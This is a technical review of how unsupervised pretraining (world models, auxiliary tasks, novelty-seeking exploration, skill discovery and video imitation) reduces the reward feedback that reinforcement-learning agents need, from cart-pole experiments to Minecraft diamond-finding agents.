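*Faster Reinforcement Learning After Pretraining Deep Networks to Predict State Dynamics* (Anderson, Lee and Elliott, 2015) describes an early demonstration on two small simulated machines. A network first learned to predict how the state would change, given the current state and a random action. The researchers then kept the hidden layers and trained an output to estimate each action's value, which is the total future reward the action should lead to, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually took the action with the highest value.

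In one task, the agent pushed a cart along a track and earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent near a goal. Without pretraining, it rarely got there. Its average reward rose steadily with more pretraining steps, and rose fastest over the first thousand.

In the other task, a pole hung from the cart and the agent had to swing it upright and keep it there. Each step earned 1 if the pole was within 45 degrees of upright and −1 if it was within 45 degrees of hanging straight down. A network with three hidden layers needed about 60,000 rewarded steps, or 67 minutes of simulated time, before its average reward rose above zero. After pretraining on 2,000 steps without reward, it needed about 22,000, or 24 minutes. Even counting the pretraining steps, the total fell by 60 percent. The final average reward also rose from about 0.3 to almost 0.6.

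Balancing the pole is a simple task, since four numbers describe the whole state of the cart and pole. A follow-up, *Can A Reinforcement Learning Agent Practice Before It Starts Learning?* (Lee and Anderson, 2017), replaced the neural network with a method that keeps a few past examples as reference points. In pole balancing, 100 practice steps reduced the number of rewarded steps needed by about 40,000. Practice didn't help in a harder task, a game about landing a spacecraft, because random actions nearly always end in a crash. The agent collected hardly any examples of good landings, so its features were of little use for recognising them.

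An agent can get better examples if it keeps predicting while it learns from reward, because it sees more of the game as it becomes more skilful. Anderson and colleagues proposed this as a next step, particularly for tasks where rewards are rare.

### UNREAL

DeepMind built such an agent, UNREAL ("unsupervised reinforcement and auxiliary learning"), a year later. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) builds UNREAL on A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of the agent in parallel. Convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns anywhere in an image, process each frame, and a recurrent layer provides memory. Two outputs give the policy and the value of the current situation.

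UNREAL adds three auxiliary tasks, extra training objectives meant only to improve the network's features. All three use a buffer of the agent's last 2,000 steps.

| Auxiliary task | What the network learns to estimate | Needs the game's reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel control | How much each patch of the screen could be made to change after each possible action | No |
| Reward prediction | Whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero, given the last three frames | Yes |
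| Value replay | The value of situations in the buffer, as additional practice for the main value output | Yes |

Pixel control divides the centre of the screen into 400 patches. Each patch has its own artificial reward, equal to the average change in its pixels from one frame to the next, and the network learns which action would maximise that change over time. The agent never uses these 400 policies to play the game. It learns them because changing what it sees requires knowing something about moving, turning and approaching objects.

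Because rewards are rare, UNREAL draws half the examples for its reward-prediction task from frames that come just before a reward. If one frame in a thousand comes just before a reward, the network sees such frames 500 times as often as it would in ordinary training.

The training procedure then minimises a single sum,

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ_c L_Q(c) + λ_RP L_RP,

where L_A3C is the loss of the original agent, L_VR comes from value replay, L_Q(c) from pixel control in patch c, and L_RP from reward prediction. The weights λ set how much each task counts. Every term depends on the same convolutional layers, so each one changes the features that the policy uses.

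Only pixel control is strictly unsupervised, because the other two tasks help the agent learn more from rewards it has already received. Pixel control still fits the definition of unsupervised pretraining only loosely, because it takes place during reward training and the network estimates the results of behaviour aimed at an artificial reward.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and laser-tag arenas seen in first person, UNREAL averaged 87 percent and A3C 54 percent, on a scale where an expert human scores 100 percent. The medians were 92 and 45 percent. UNREAL reached A3C's best score in about a tenth as many steps as A3C on average, and in an eighteenth as many on one maze. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880 percent of the human score, but a few very high scores inflate that average, and the median was 250 percent. These figures come from the three best runs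 among many with different settings, though UNREAL was also less sensitive to the settings than A3C.

Unsupervised learning doesn't account for all of the tenfold reduction in rewarded steps. Jaderberg and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the agent to find out what each contributed. Each auxiliary task substantially improved A3C when added alone, including the two that depend on reward, and combinations of tasks improved it further.

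A separate test on three mazes compared unsupervised tasks, with settings tuned for each. Learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting the next change. Reconstructing the current image, the most familiar of these tasks, came last. It sped up learning at first but left the agent with a lower final score than plain A3C. The researchers suspected that reconstruction made the network focus on irrelevant parts of the image, because objects that bring reward are rarely in view.

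### How DreamerV3 learns from predicted episodes

Reconstruction did much better in a later agent with a different design. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after its actions. It works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses each observation xₜ into a short code zₜ.
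2. A recurrent network combines earlier codes and actions into a memory hₜ. From the memory alone, it predicts what the code zₜ will be.
3. From hₜ and zₜ together, a decoder reconstructs the observation, and two smaller outputs predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.
4. A policy network, called the actor, practises inside the model. It starts from a situation in the agent's stored experience and chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next code and reward. This repeats for about 15 steps. A further network, the critic, estimates the reward that would come later.

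The short predicted episodes are called imagined episodes. The actor trains only on these, and all the networks learn at the same time while the agent plays. The loss for the world model is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep.

L_pred is the sum of the errors in reconstructing the observation, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode continues. L_dyn trains the recurrent network to predict the codes, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. Codes with no information would be the easiest to predict, but the decoder could not reconstruct the observation from them. The method also ignores L_dyn and L_rep once the mismatch between the predicted and actual codes falls below about 1.44 bits, which keeps L_rep from removing more information from the codes.

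A world model can reduce the reward feedback an agent needs by giving the actor useful features and by letting it practise on imagined steps as well as real ones. In Minecraft, for example, the procedure trains on each real step about 32 times. If each replay starts an imagined episode of 15 steps, the actor practises on 480 imagined steps for each real one. The world model's own reward predictor supplies the rewards for the imagined steps, so they require no further feedback from the game.

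DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a designed sequence of easier tasks. An earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives scores for DMLab, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks similar to those in Labyrinth. After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 averaged 71 percent of the human score, with each task's score capped at 100 percent. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, averaged 36 percent, and IMPALA, another agent without a world model, averaged 31 percent. IMPALA needed a billion steps to reach 66 percent, though it was not designed to save data.

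DreamerV3 learns in fewer steps but needs more computation. With the amount of replay used in Minecraft and DMLab, the PPO program ran about ten times faster.

### Which signal shapes the features

These scores combine the effects of better features and imagined practice. To isolate the effect of the features, Hafner and colleagues ran an ablation on 14 varied tasks, comparing the full agent with two altered versions that both still practised on imagined episodes.

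One version blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction before they reached the representation, the internal features that the actor and critic use. The agent still learned to predict rewards and trained its policy to earn them, but it used features that reward prediction had not adjusted. The other version blocked the gradients from reconstruction, so the features had to be learned mostly from reward and value prediction.

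The agent's performance depended predominantly on reconstruction. Gradients from reward and value prediction brought a further improvement on only some of the tasks.

This comparison supports the claim about pretraining more directly than the UNREAL scores do, because the two versions differ in which signal teaches the features. It also agrees with the bit counts. In Minecraft, the decoder reconstructs 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers for each image, while the reward is one number and usually zero. On most of the tasks, an agent apparently hardly needed reward to learn features, though it did need reward to learn what to do.

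The ablation did not treat the two signals quite equally, because the rest of DreamerV3 was built around a decoder. Without reconstruction, L_rep still pushes the codes to be easy to predict, and infrequent rewards may be too weak to keep useful detail in them. Another design might make better use of reward. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns its model from task signals such as reward and value, has a median of 693 percent of the human score on Atari after 200 million steps, compared with 830 percent for DreamerV3. The ablation therefore shows what DreamerV3 relies on, but MuZero's score suggests that reward can also teach good features, at least in Atari games, where points are often frequent.

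In both versions, reward also affects the world model indirectly, because the actor learns from reward and its actions help determine which observations the model trains on. Blocking gradients doesn't remove this effect. Removing it would require finishing training the features before the agent saw any reward. Hafner and colleagues suggested pretraining on unlabelled data as a future use of their finding.

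### Predicting the wrong things

The main objection to learning features by prediction is that most of what an agent sees has nothing to do with its task. A reconstruction loss adds up errors over all the pixels. If a ball covers 16 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, it makes up 0.4 percent of the image, and a network can get a low loss while leaving it out. A moving background makes this worse. Leaves blowing behind a robot look different in every frame, so the code has to carry new details each time for the decoder to reproduce them, which uses capacity that could have represented the robot's arm.

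This objection applies to the maze experiments with UNREAL, because Labyrinth's walls and floors shimmer and pulse. Erhan's group had raised the same problem for pretraining on digits.

But DreamerV3 relies on reconstruction and does well in three-dimensional worlds. It also scored slightly higher than a specialised method on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with random levels and visual distractions (66.0 against 64.9 on a normalised scale, though with only one run of DreamerV3 per game). One possible explanation is network size. The UNREAL agent had two small convolutional layers and a memory of 256 units, while DreamerV3 usually has 200 million parameters. A large network may have enough capacity to represent irrelevant details, such as wallpaper, as well as the objects that give reward, such as apples. Pretraining also hurt Erhan's narrow networks but helped the wide ones, and larger versions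 of DreamerV3 need fewer steps to learn a task. However, the two agents differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that size is the cause.

Anderson's cart task included a small test of irrelevant detail. Five of the numbers in the cart's state were random noise, and pretraining still helped even though the network had to predict their changes too. This was easier than predicting the leaves behind the robot, because the best guess for the change in a random number between 0 and 1 is 0.5 minus its current value, which takes little capacity to compute.

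### Prediction without pixels

One way to answer the objection is to have the world model predict an observation's features, in what is called latent space, instead of its pixels. The model then needs no decoder to reconstruct the image. The risk is collapse, in which the encoder gives every observation the same features and prediction becomes trivial.

Contrastive losses prevent collapse by training the network to pick out the true observation from a group that also contains others, which it can't do if they all have the same features. The network can still use a distinctive background to choose, so the features it learns may not be relevant to the task. Many other methods without a decoder train on randomly shifted copies of each image, but a shift can push a small, important object out of the frame.

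Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, avoided both the decoder and the shifted copies. They kept DreamerV3's design but replaced the reconstruction loss with

L_BT = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over a batch of stored steps, between feature i computed from the world model's state and feature j computed by the encoder from the image. The first sum trains matching features to agree. The second, weighted by α, discourages different features from encoding the same information. A network that collapsed to constant features would have a high loss, because a constant feature correlates with nothing.

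The researchers compared the agents on 20 simulated control tasks and 50 tasks for a robot arm, with five runs of each. R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 on average and trained 1.59 times as fast. On these standard tasks, not reconstructing pixels saved computation but did not clearly reduce the number of rewarded steps needed. The capacity DreamerV3 wasted on pixels apparently had not hurt its performance much.

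The result was different when the important objects were tiny. In a new set of tasks called DMC-Subtle, the researchers shrank these objects, in one case to a third of the original size. If that refers to width, the object covers a ninth as many pixels and contributes about a ninth as much to a reconstruction loss. R2-Dreamer had substantial gains on these tasks, as the objection would predict. However, DMC-Subtle does not test moving backgrounds. The comparison is also imperfect because the DreamerV3 scores came from its original program and the R2-Dreamer scores from a new one.

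These results refine the DreamerV3 ablation by showing that the agent needed an unsupervised signal to shape its features, but not necessarily one from reconstructing the image. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) supports this with an agent that used a different loss in latent space and matched the original Dreamer on Crafter, a simple survival game. Its researchers expect that world models without reconstruction could learn from less data in complex settings with rare rewards, but they have not yet identified and tested environments where this would happen.

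## Agents pretrained before they see any reward

Most of the agents in the previous section trained on prediction and reward at the same time, so reward always had some influence on what they saw. A stricter test is to finish pretraining before giving the agent any reward.

### A long phase without reward, then a short one with it

In the first phase, an agent acts in a simulated world or learns from recordings of other agents for perhaps millions of steps without any reward. Researchers then turn on the reward, fine-tune the network for a fixed and much smaller number of steps, and measure its final performance. For comparison, they train a network with random initial weights for the same number of rewarded steps. They don't count the first-phase steps toward this limit because collecting them doesn't require anyone to define a task or judge an attempt.

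This test gives each agent the same number of rewarded steps and compares their scores. A higher score means that the agent made better use of those steps, but the test does not measure how many more steps the randomly initialized network would have needed to reach the same score.

The best-known version is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 rewarded steps in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play, compared with about 39 days in ordinary Atari training. The usual measure is the human-normalised score,

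(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which is 0 percent for random play and 100 percent for an expert human. Researchers usually report the median over the games. The 26 games are the ones in which an earlier algorithm had managed to beat random play, so the benchmark leaves out games where reward is hardest to find.

### Learning features from recorded play

Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings for the first phase. The recordings contained frames and actions but no scores. Their method, SGI, trained an encoder on three objectives:

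1. Predict the features of future frames from the current features and the actions taken.
2. Work out from two successive frames which action the agent took between them. This favours features that the agent can control over ones such as a moving background.
3. Choose a situation as a goal and learn which actions lead towards it. The reward here comes from the goal, so it requires no score from the game.

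After 100,000 rewarded steps, the median score was 67.9 percent with pretraining and 34.3 percent without. Scores also rose with encoder size, from 42.3 percent for a smaller encoder to 75.3 percent for a larger one, although the larger one also had twice as much data. Ordinary fine-tuning lost most of the gain from pretraining, so the pretrained features were easy to damage.

The source of the recordings makes the reduction in reward feedback harder to interpret. Schwarzer's group tried four sets of recordings, and two of them, including the one behind the best results, came from agents that had learned from the game's score. SGI's pretraining used no scores, but those recordings still showed situations that a score-seeking player reaches. Part of the need for reward feedback had therefore shifted to the training of the earlier agents.

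### Exploring for the sake of novelty

An agent that collects its own data avoids this problem, but it needs something to guide its exploration. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. A later task might reward any situation, so the agent should explore as widely as possible beforehand. Their method, APT, aims to maximise the entropy of the situations the agent visits, which is highest when the visits are spread evenly.

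Estimating that entropy directly from images is very hard. APT instead encodes each image as a short list of features z and compares it with a batch of stored situations. The reward for arriving at z is

r(z) = log(1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖ⁿ),

where z₁ to z_k are its k nearest neighbours in the batch and n is the number of features. With a single feature and neighbours 3 units away, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. Once the agent has been there often and the neighbours are only 0.1 away, it is about 0.10, and the agent does better elsewhere. A contrastive loss trains the features while the agent explores.

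The first test used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent learns to move. After pretraining for 5 million steps without reward, APT learned every task faster than DrQ, the same learning method without pretraining. The advantage was clearest on tasks with rare rewards, which are very hard to learn from scratch. Each result is an average of only three runs.

On Atari 100k, APT pretrained for 250 million steps, or 2,500 for every rewarded step. Its median score was 47.5 percent, compared with 26.8 percent for DrQ. That is a gain of 77 percent, although the paper's text gives it as 54 percent. Part of the gain came from updating the network twice as often as DrQ did. At DrQ's update rate, APT scored 41.5 percent, still 55 percent higher than DrQ. But SPR, an agent that learns to predict its own future features while it earns reward, also scored 41.5 percent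 without any pretraining, so a better learning method saved about as much reward as 250 million steps of exploration.

Two further tests separate the visual features APT learned from the behaviour it learned. When the encoder kept its random weights throughout, the median was 33.2 percent, so exploration brought some benefit even without learned features. When Liu and Abbeel kept the features but replaced the layers that choose and value actions with random ones, the agent did worse in four games out of five, so pretraining had given it useful behaviour as well as features. In Alien, for example, its score fell from 2,615 to 1,755.

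In some games, seeking novelty is nearly the same as playing for points. In Ms. Pac-Man, moving to new parts of the maze means eating dots, which are worth points. After 5 million steps without reward, an APT agent scored 687 in that game, compared with 307 for random play and 961 for DrQ after 100,000 steps with reward.

### Learning skills and finding the right one

APT produces a single exploratory policy, which then has to change for each new task. *APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) adds skill discovery to APT. The agent then learns a family of policies, each labelled by a vector, so learning a task can begin with a search for the right vector.

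APS rests on the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the situation,

r = φ · w,

where φ is a list of features and w, the task vector, gives the weight of each. The network also learns successor features ψ, which estimate how much of each feature the agent will encounter in future if it takes a given action, with later steps counting for less. The value of the action is then ψ · w. For example, there might be one feature for being near a ladder and another for being near an enemy. If going up leads to (3, 1) and going left leads to (2, 0), then a task with weights (1, −2) gives going up a value of 1 and going left a value of 2. A task that ignores enemies, with weights (1, 0), reverses the choice. The agent can switch between the two tasks without further learning, though real learned features rarely have such clear meanings.

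During the 250 million steps without the game's score, APS draws a new random w every 10 steps (five numbers in the Atari experiments). It rewards the agent for φ · w, and for novelty in the same way as APT. When the score becomes available, the agent plays for ten episodes or 40,000 steps, whichever comes first, and ordinary linear regression finds the w that best predicts the score. The remaining 60,000 steps are for fine-tuning.

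APS's median score was 58.8 percent with fine-tuning and 49.2 percent without it. Fitting five numbers on at most 40,000 rewarded steps gave the agent nearly twice the median score that DrQ reached with 100,000. This strongly supports the idea that attaching reward to concepts takes little reward feedback. However, APS beat the human score in only 8 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, where points are rare, it scored 118 and the human scored 69,571. Five features cannot express every reward, and an agent that rarely scores has almost no rewards to fit a regression to.

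### A benchmark that no method solved

Liu and Abbeel soon took part in a much less favourable test with Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021). *URLB*, short for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, compared eight methods of unsupervised pretraining, including APT and APS. All eight used the same learning program and differed only in the reward the agent gave itself. The benchmark has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each. Agents had up to 2 million steps without task reward and then 100,000 with it, and the researchers repeated every combination ten times.

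The methods fall into three groups. The first rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. The second, which includes APT, rewards it for visiting a wide range of states. The third, which includes APS, trains skills that an observer could tell apart.

Each agent learned either from images or from states, which are lists of exact joint positions and speeds. A state already contains the concepts that an agent would otherwise have to extract from pixels, so any benefit from pretraining on states must come mainly from the behaviour the agent learned.

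Laskin and colleagues counted the benchmark as solved if a pretrained agent with 100,000 rewarded steps matched one that had trained on reward for 2 million, 20 times as many. None of the methods achieved this, and the best reached 40 to 70 percent of the target performance.

When agents received states as input, a randomly initialised network was competitive with most of the pretrained ones. In the two-legged walking task it scored 748 out of 1,000, and four of the pretrained agents scored between 713 and 828. The four-legged robot was an exception, presumably because staying upright on four legs is hard enough to be worth practising in advance. It scored 229 for walking when it started from random weights. Pretraining for 2 million steps raised that score to 826 with one reward for poor prediction and to 721 with another, but a third such reward, known as curiosity, lowered it to 143.

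The random network performed worse with images, which suggests that learning to process images was an important part of the benefit of pretraining. Most methods also lost 20 to 50 percent of their performance when they used images.

Longer pretraining did not reliably improve final performance. Of the study's 18 curves of final performance against pretraining length, one for each combination of method group, body and type of input, nine were flat or falling. The table gives the two-legged walker's average scores over its four tasks, learning from images, after 100,000 rewarded steps.

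| Steps without reward | Curiosity | Disagreement between models | ProtoRL | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| 100,000 | 245 | 145 | 275 | 64 |
| 500,000 | 294 | 309 | 225 | 62 |
| 1 million | 298 | 365 | 267 | 65 |
| 2 million | 251 | 367 | 269 | 61 |

Curiosity more than doubled the score after 100,000 pretraining steps, and the next 1.9 million added almost nothing. Disagreement, which trains several prediction models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ, improved for about a million steps. ProtoRL is a relative of APT that first groups similar images. APT did about half as well as no pretraining, although it was among the best methods when it learned from states.

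### Why more practice did not help

APT's poor result is probably due in part to its features. The original version trained them with a contrastive loss, while the benchmark's version trained them by predicting the next situation and the action. APT uses its features to judge what is new, so if two very different postures have similar features, the agent has no reason to try both. The Atari experiments also show this dependence. Without contrastive learning and altered copies of the images, APT's median fell from 47.5 to 21.2 percent, below DrQ's.

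A new screen in an Atari game is often a sign of progress, but a walking robot can find endless new positions while lying on the floor. Laskin and colleagues hypothesised that this was why the skill methods did poorly. Those methods need a second network to recognise which skill the agent is performing, so designers keep the set of skills small. With only 16 skills, the easiest ones to tell apart may be 16 ways of lying down. Earlier experiments had hidden this weakness because their episodes ended when the robot fell over, which gave the agent a signal that falling was bad. Still, small sets of skills were not always a handicap. After only 100,000 steps without reward, APS, learning from states, led on all four tasks for the four-legged robot and scored 664 at walking.

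*METRA* (2023) changed how an agent decides that two skills are different. It learns features in which the distance between two situations is at most the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. Two ways of lying down are a few steps apart, so their features must be similar, while those of two distant places can be very different. The limit is set by the shorter of the two journeys, so *METRA* can understate how hard it is to go the other way. For example, a walker may fall in a few steps but need many to get up, and *METRA* still has to place standing and lying close together.

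Switching to the task's reward can also destroy what the network has learned. By the end of the first phase, the agent's value estimates measure novelty, perhaps on a scale ten times larger than the new reward's, so the first updates make large corrections throughout the network. Liu and Abbeel suspected that such a mismatch explained APT's weaker results in games with frequent points. It might also explain some of the flat curves in the benchmark, since a longer first phase gives the network more time to adapt to the wrong scale, but Laskin's group did not investigate other ways of fine-tuning.

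### Learning from a store of experience

Kim, Park and Levine (2024), in *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, changed both the source of the data and the switch between rewards. Their agent does not explore in the first phase. It learns skills from a fixed store of past experience, using features in which the distance between two situations matches the fewest steps between them. Each skill has a vector z, and its reward is the distance the agent moves in direction z:

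r = (ξ(s′) − ξ(s)) · z,

where ξ(s) and ξ(s′) are the features before and after a step. For a new task, the method finds z by regression, as APS does, or derives it from the goal if the goal is known. On the control tasks, the regression used rewards for about 0.2 percent of the stored steps. The method then puts the task's reward on the same scale as the earlier one and fine-tunes the chosen skill.

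The obvious comparison is with an agent that pretrains on the same stored data but with the task's actual rewards. That agent ought to have the advantage, because its pretraining is directed at the task. The table gives scores out of 100 after fine-tuning. IQL is the learning rule that Kim's agent used on these tasks, and Cal-QL is a specialised method that did best among earlier methods.

| Task | Pretrained without reward | Pretrained with reward, IQL | Pretrained with reward, Cal-QL |
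|---|---|---|---|
| Largest maze, first dataset | 54 | 29 | 5 |
| Largest maze, second dataset | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| Large maze, first dataset | 95 | 59 | 95 |
| Large maze, second dataset | 88 | 51 | 90 |
| Kitchen, first dataset | 75 | 60 | 79 |
| Kitchen, second dataset | 74 | 48 | 80 |

Pretraining without reward beat the same learning rule with reward on all six tasks. It did far better than Cal-QL in the largest maze, about as well in the smaller one and slightly worse in the kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete a series of chores. One pretrained network could also be used for several tasks, and on the control suite it did as well as or better than networks pretrained separately for each task.

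Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage to the features the network learns. A network that pretrains on a single task tends to give successive situations nearly identical features, and this happened much less when it pretrained on many invented tasks. Carrying over the value network also mattered more than carrying over the policy. Both observations fit the claim that the hard part is learning to represent the domain. However, feature similarity is only known to correlate with poor performance and may not cause it.

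However, the experiment doesn't show a large reduction in reward labels. During fine-tuning, the agent trained on the stored steps again, this time with the task's rewards attached, so the two agents ended up with much the same reward information but used it at different stages. Reward apparently did little to help the agent learn the features, but the agent still needed it afterwards. Kim's group also found that the method is less effective when the stored data are all narrow and closely match the task.

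Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) also pretrained an agent on recorded behaviour without rewards. In *Future-conditioned Unsupervised Pretraining for Decision Transformer*, they trained a transformer to predict each action from the past and a summary of what happened next. Once the agent receives rewards, it learns which futures earn high rewards and acts as though one of them were about to happen. It matched or beat a version pretrained with rewards, especially when the recorded behaviour was poor.

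Some researchers avoid fine-tuning by pretraining a behavioural foundation model, a network that can turn any reward function into a policy without further training. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents one that controls a simulated human body. Its training used recordings of human movement to steer its practice towards natural behaviour. This raises the question of copying again, since the recordings show the network which movements are worth making. Even zero-shot use generally requires the reward for a sample of stored situations, so that the model can find the right policy. A program can compute these rewards with almost no effort, but a person might have to judge thousands of situations. Zero-shot use also did significantly worse than fine-tuning when Kim's group compared the two using the same pretrained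 skills, because skills learned from limited data are rarely perfect.

### Robots

On a physical robot, steps without reward still take machine time. At ten actions a second, 100,000 steps take just under three hours. The 2 million steps of the benchmark's first phase would take 56 hours, and APT's 5 million would take almost six days, without counting the time to pick the robot up, reset the scene and replace worn parts. A robot that seeks novelty may also damage itself or its surroundings. Exploration saves the effort of defining and judging tasks, but it uses a lot of the machine time that makes robot learning expensive.

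A less demanding option is to reuse features learned from existing pictures and videos. In Liu and Abbeel's early tests on the control suite, features pretrained on ImageNet photographs did no better than learning from scratch. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compared three well-known sets of pretrained visual features, kept frozen while the robot learned, with a small convolutional network trained from random weights on altered copies of its own images. The small network was competitive across several learning methods and kinds of task, in simulation and on a real robot.

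Hansen and colleagues attribute the result to differences between the pretraining images and those from a robot's camera. A network that has learned to distinguish dog breeds may not detect that a gripper is a centimetre too far to the left. Fine-tuning the features on the robot's own images reduced the problem, so the result counts against frozen features more than against pretraining in general. The measured benefit of pretraining also depends on how the from-scratch agent is trained. Altering that agent's training images takes almost no extra work, and a test that omits this step will overstate what pretraining saves.

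In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schneider, Krug and colleagues gave pretrained visual features to agents that learn a world model, and tested them on simulated control tasks. The features did not reduce the number of steps the agents needed to learn the tasks or help them cope with unfamiliar conditions. A plausible reason is that a world model like DreamerV3's already learns good features from the frames the agent sees, so features pretrained on other photographs may add little.

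The largest gains in simulation came from experience with the same body in the same environment, as in Kim's mazes. For real robots, this is a reason to keep and reuse data from every earlier trial, including failures, since collecting that data takes no further machine time.

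## Minecraft: three ways of reaching a diamond

Researchers often study long tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a randomly generated world of blocks. One popular task is to find a diamond, and between 2022 and 2025 three projects trained agents that could do it. Video PreTraining imitated online videos before training on reward, DreamerV3 used no human data, and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings without practising in the game.

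### Twelve items and half a million actions

The player starts with nothing in an unfamiliar world and has to collect twelve items, roughly in this order:

log, planks, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, iron ore, furnace, iron ingot, iron pickaxe, diamond.

Each pickaxe can mine the material for a better one, and the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Some steps use up several earlier items. For example, a furnace takes eight pieces of cobblestone, and an iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots and two sticks. Diamonds lie deep underground, near lava and monsters.

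In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave an agent almost the same controls as a human player. The agent received the screen image 20 times a second and each time chose from about half a million combinations of key presses and mouse movements. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is 24,000 actions at this rate. Even getting a log requires holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that already faced a tree and had a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step would get a log about once in 10^18 attempts.

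An agent that starts from random behaviour would therefore learn nothing from a reward for the diamond alone. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as one of Minecraft's difficulties that an agent typically gets no feedback until it reaches its final goal. All three diamond projects also rewarded the items needed along the way, so their designers had already worked out the route for the agent.

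### Video PreTraining

The web has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker's group, most of whom worked at OpenAI, recovered the actions and used them as follows:

1. Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play, including their key presses and mouse movements. A network called an inverse dynamics model learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it. On new recordings, it got 90.6 percent of key presses right.
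2. The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of online video and kept the 70,000 hours that showed the right version of the game without logos or other overlays. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action.
3. A policy network learned to predict each of these actions from the frames up to that point. Training a policy to imitate recorded actions in this way is called behavioural cloning.
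4. The policy trained further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first minutes of new games, and then on reward.

Inferring an action from its result is easier than predicting it. If a block of wood disappears, the player was probably hitting it, but predicting the hit requires guessing what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model needed only about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recorded actions, which cost about $2,000, would have been enough to train it.

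The policy from step 3, trained by imitation alone, made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and it never made a wooden pickaxe.

For reward training, the researchers set the agent a harder goal, a pickaxe made from three diamonds, and gave it ten minutes per episode. The agent earned points for 15 kinds of items, with more points for later items. Collecting everything up to the iron pickaxe was worth 24 points, and each diamond added 2.7. The same reward had very different effects depending on which model training started from.

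| Start of reward training | Average reward | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | An occasional stick from breaking leaves, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Imitation of all the videos | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no ingots |
| Imitation of all the videos, then of early-game videos | About 25 | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

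Human players with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15 percent of episodes.

The run from random weights is the most important control here because it shows that reward training depended on the videos. The random network never got far enough to compare, so the results don't give a ratio between the amounts of reward feedback needed with and without the videos. Each result also comes from a single run.

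Pretraining on videos made learning from reward possible, but the reward training still took a very large amount of play. Baker and colleagues give its length as 14 billion steps in one place and 16.8 billion in another. Even the lower figure is about 194,000 hours of play, or 22 years, which is nearly three times the length of the videos.

### Staying close to the pretrained policy

An agent can lose a pretrained skill before it has a chance to use it. The pretrained policy was trained on video of players smelting iron, but it gets no reward for smelting until it has learned to find ore and build a furnace. In the meantime, updates that make it better at chopping trees may overwrite what it learned about furnaces.

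The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training loss,

L = ρ KL(π₀, π) = ρ Σₐ π₀(a) ln(π₀(a) / π(a)),

where π₀ is the frozen pretrained policy, π is the policy in training, and the sum runs over all possible actions a. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose that the pretrained policy opens the furnace 10 percent of the time when it stands in front of one. If the new policy does so 5 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If it does so only 0.1 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.37. The penalty therefore permits moderate changes but makes it costly to give up a habit entirely.

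The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 percent after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, which would bring it to about 0.03. As the weight shrank, reward could gradually override the human habits. The penalty also replaced the usual bonus for random exploration, so when the agent had no reason to prefer one action over another, it did what a human player might do.

Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. The agent learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already get before reward training.

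### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 started from random weights. It learns a world model as it plays, and practises inside that model. Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. In each episode, the agent earned one point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items. It also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 points for each heart it lost. All ten copies found at least one diamond during training, but at the end they found diamonds in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

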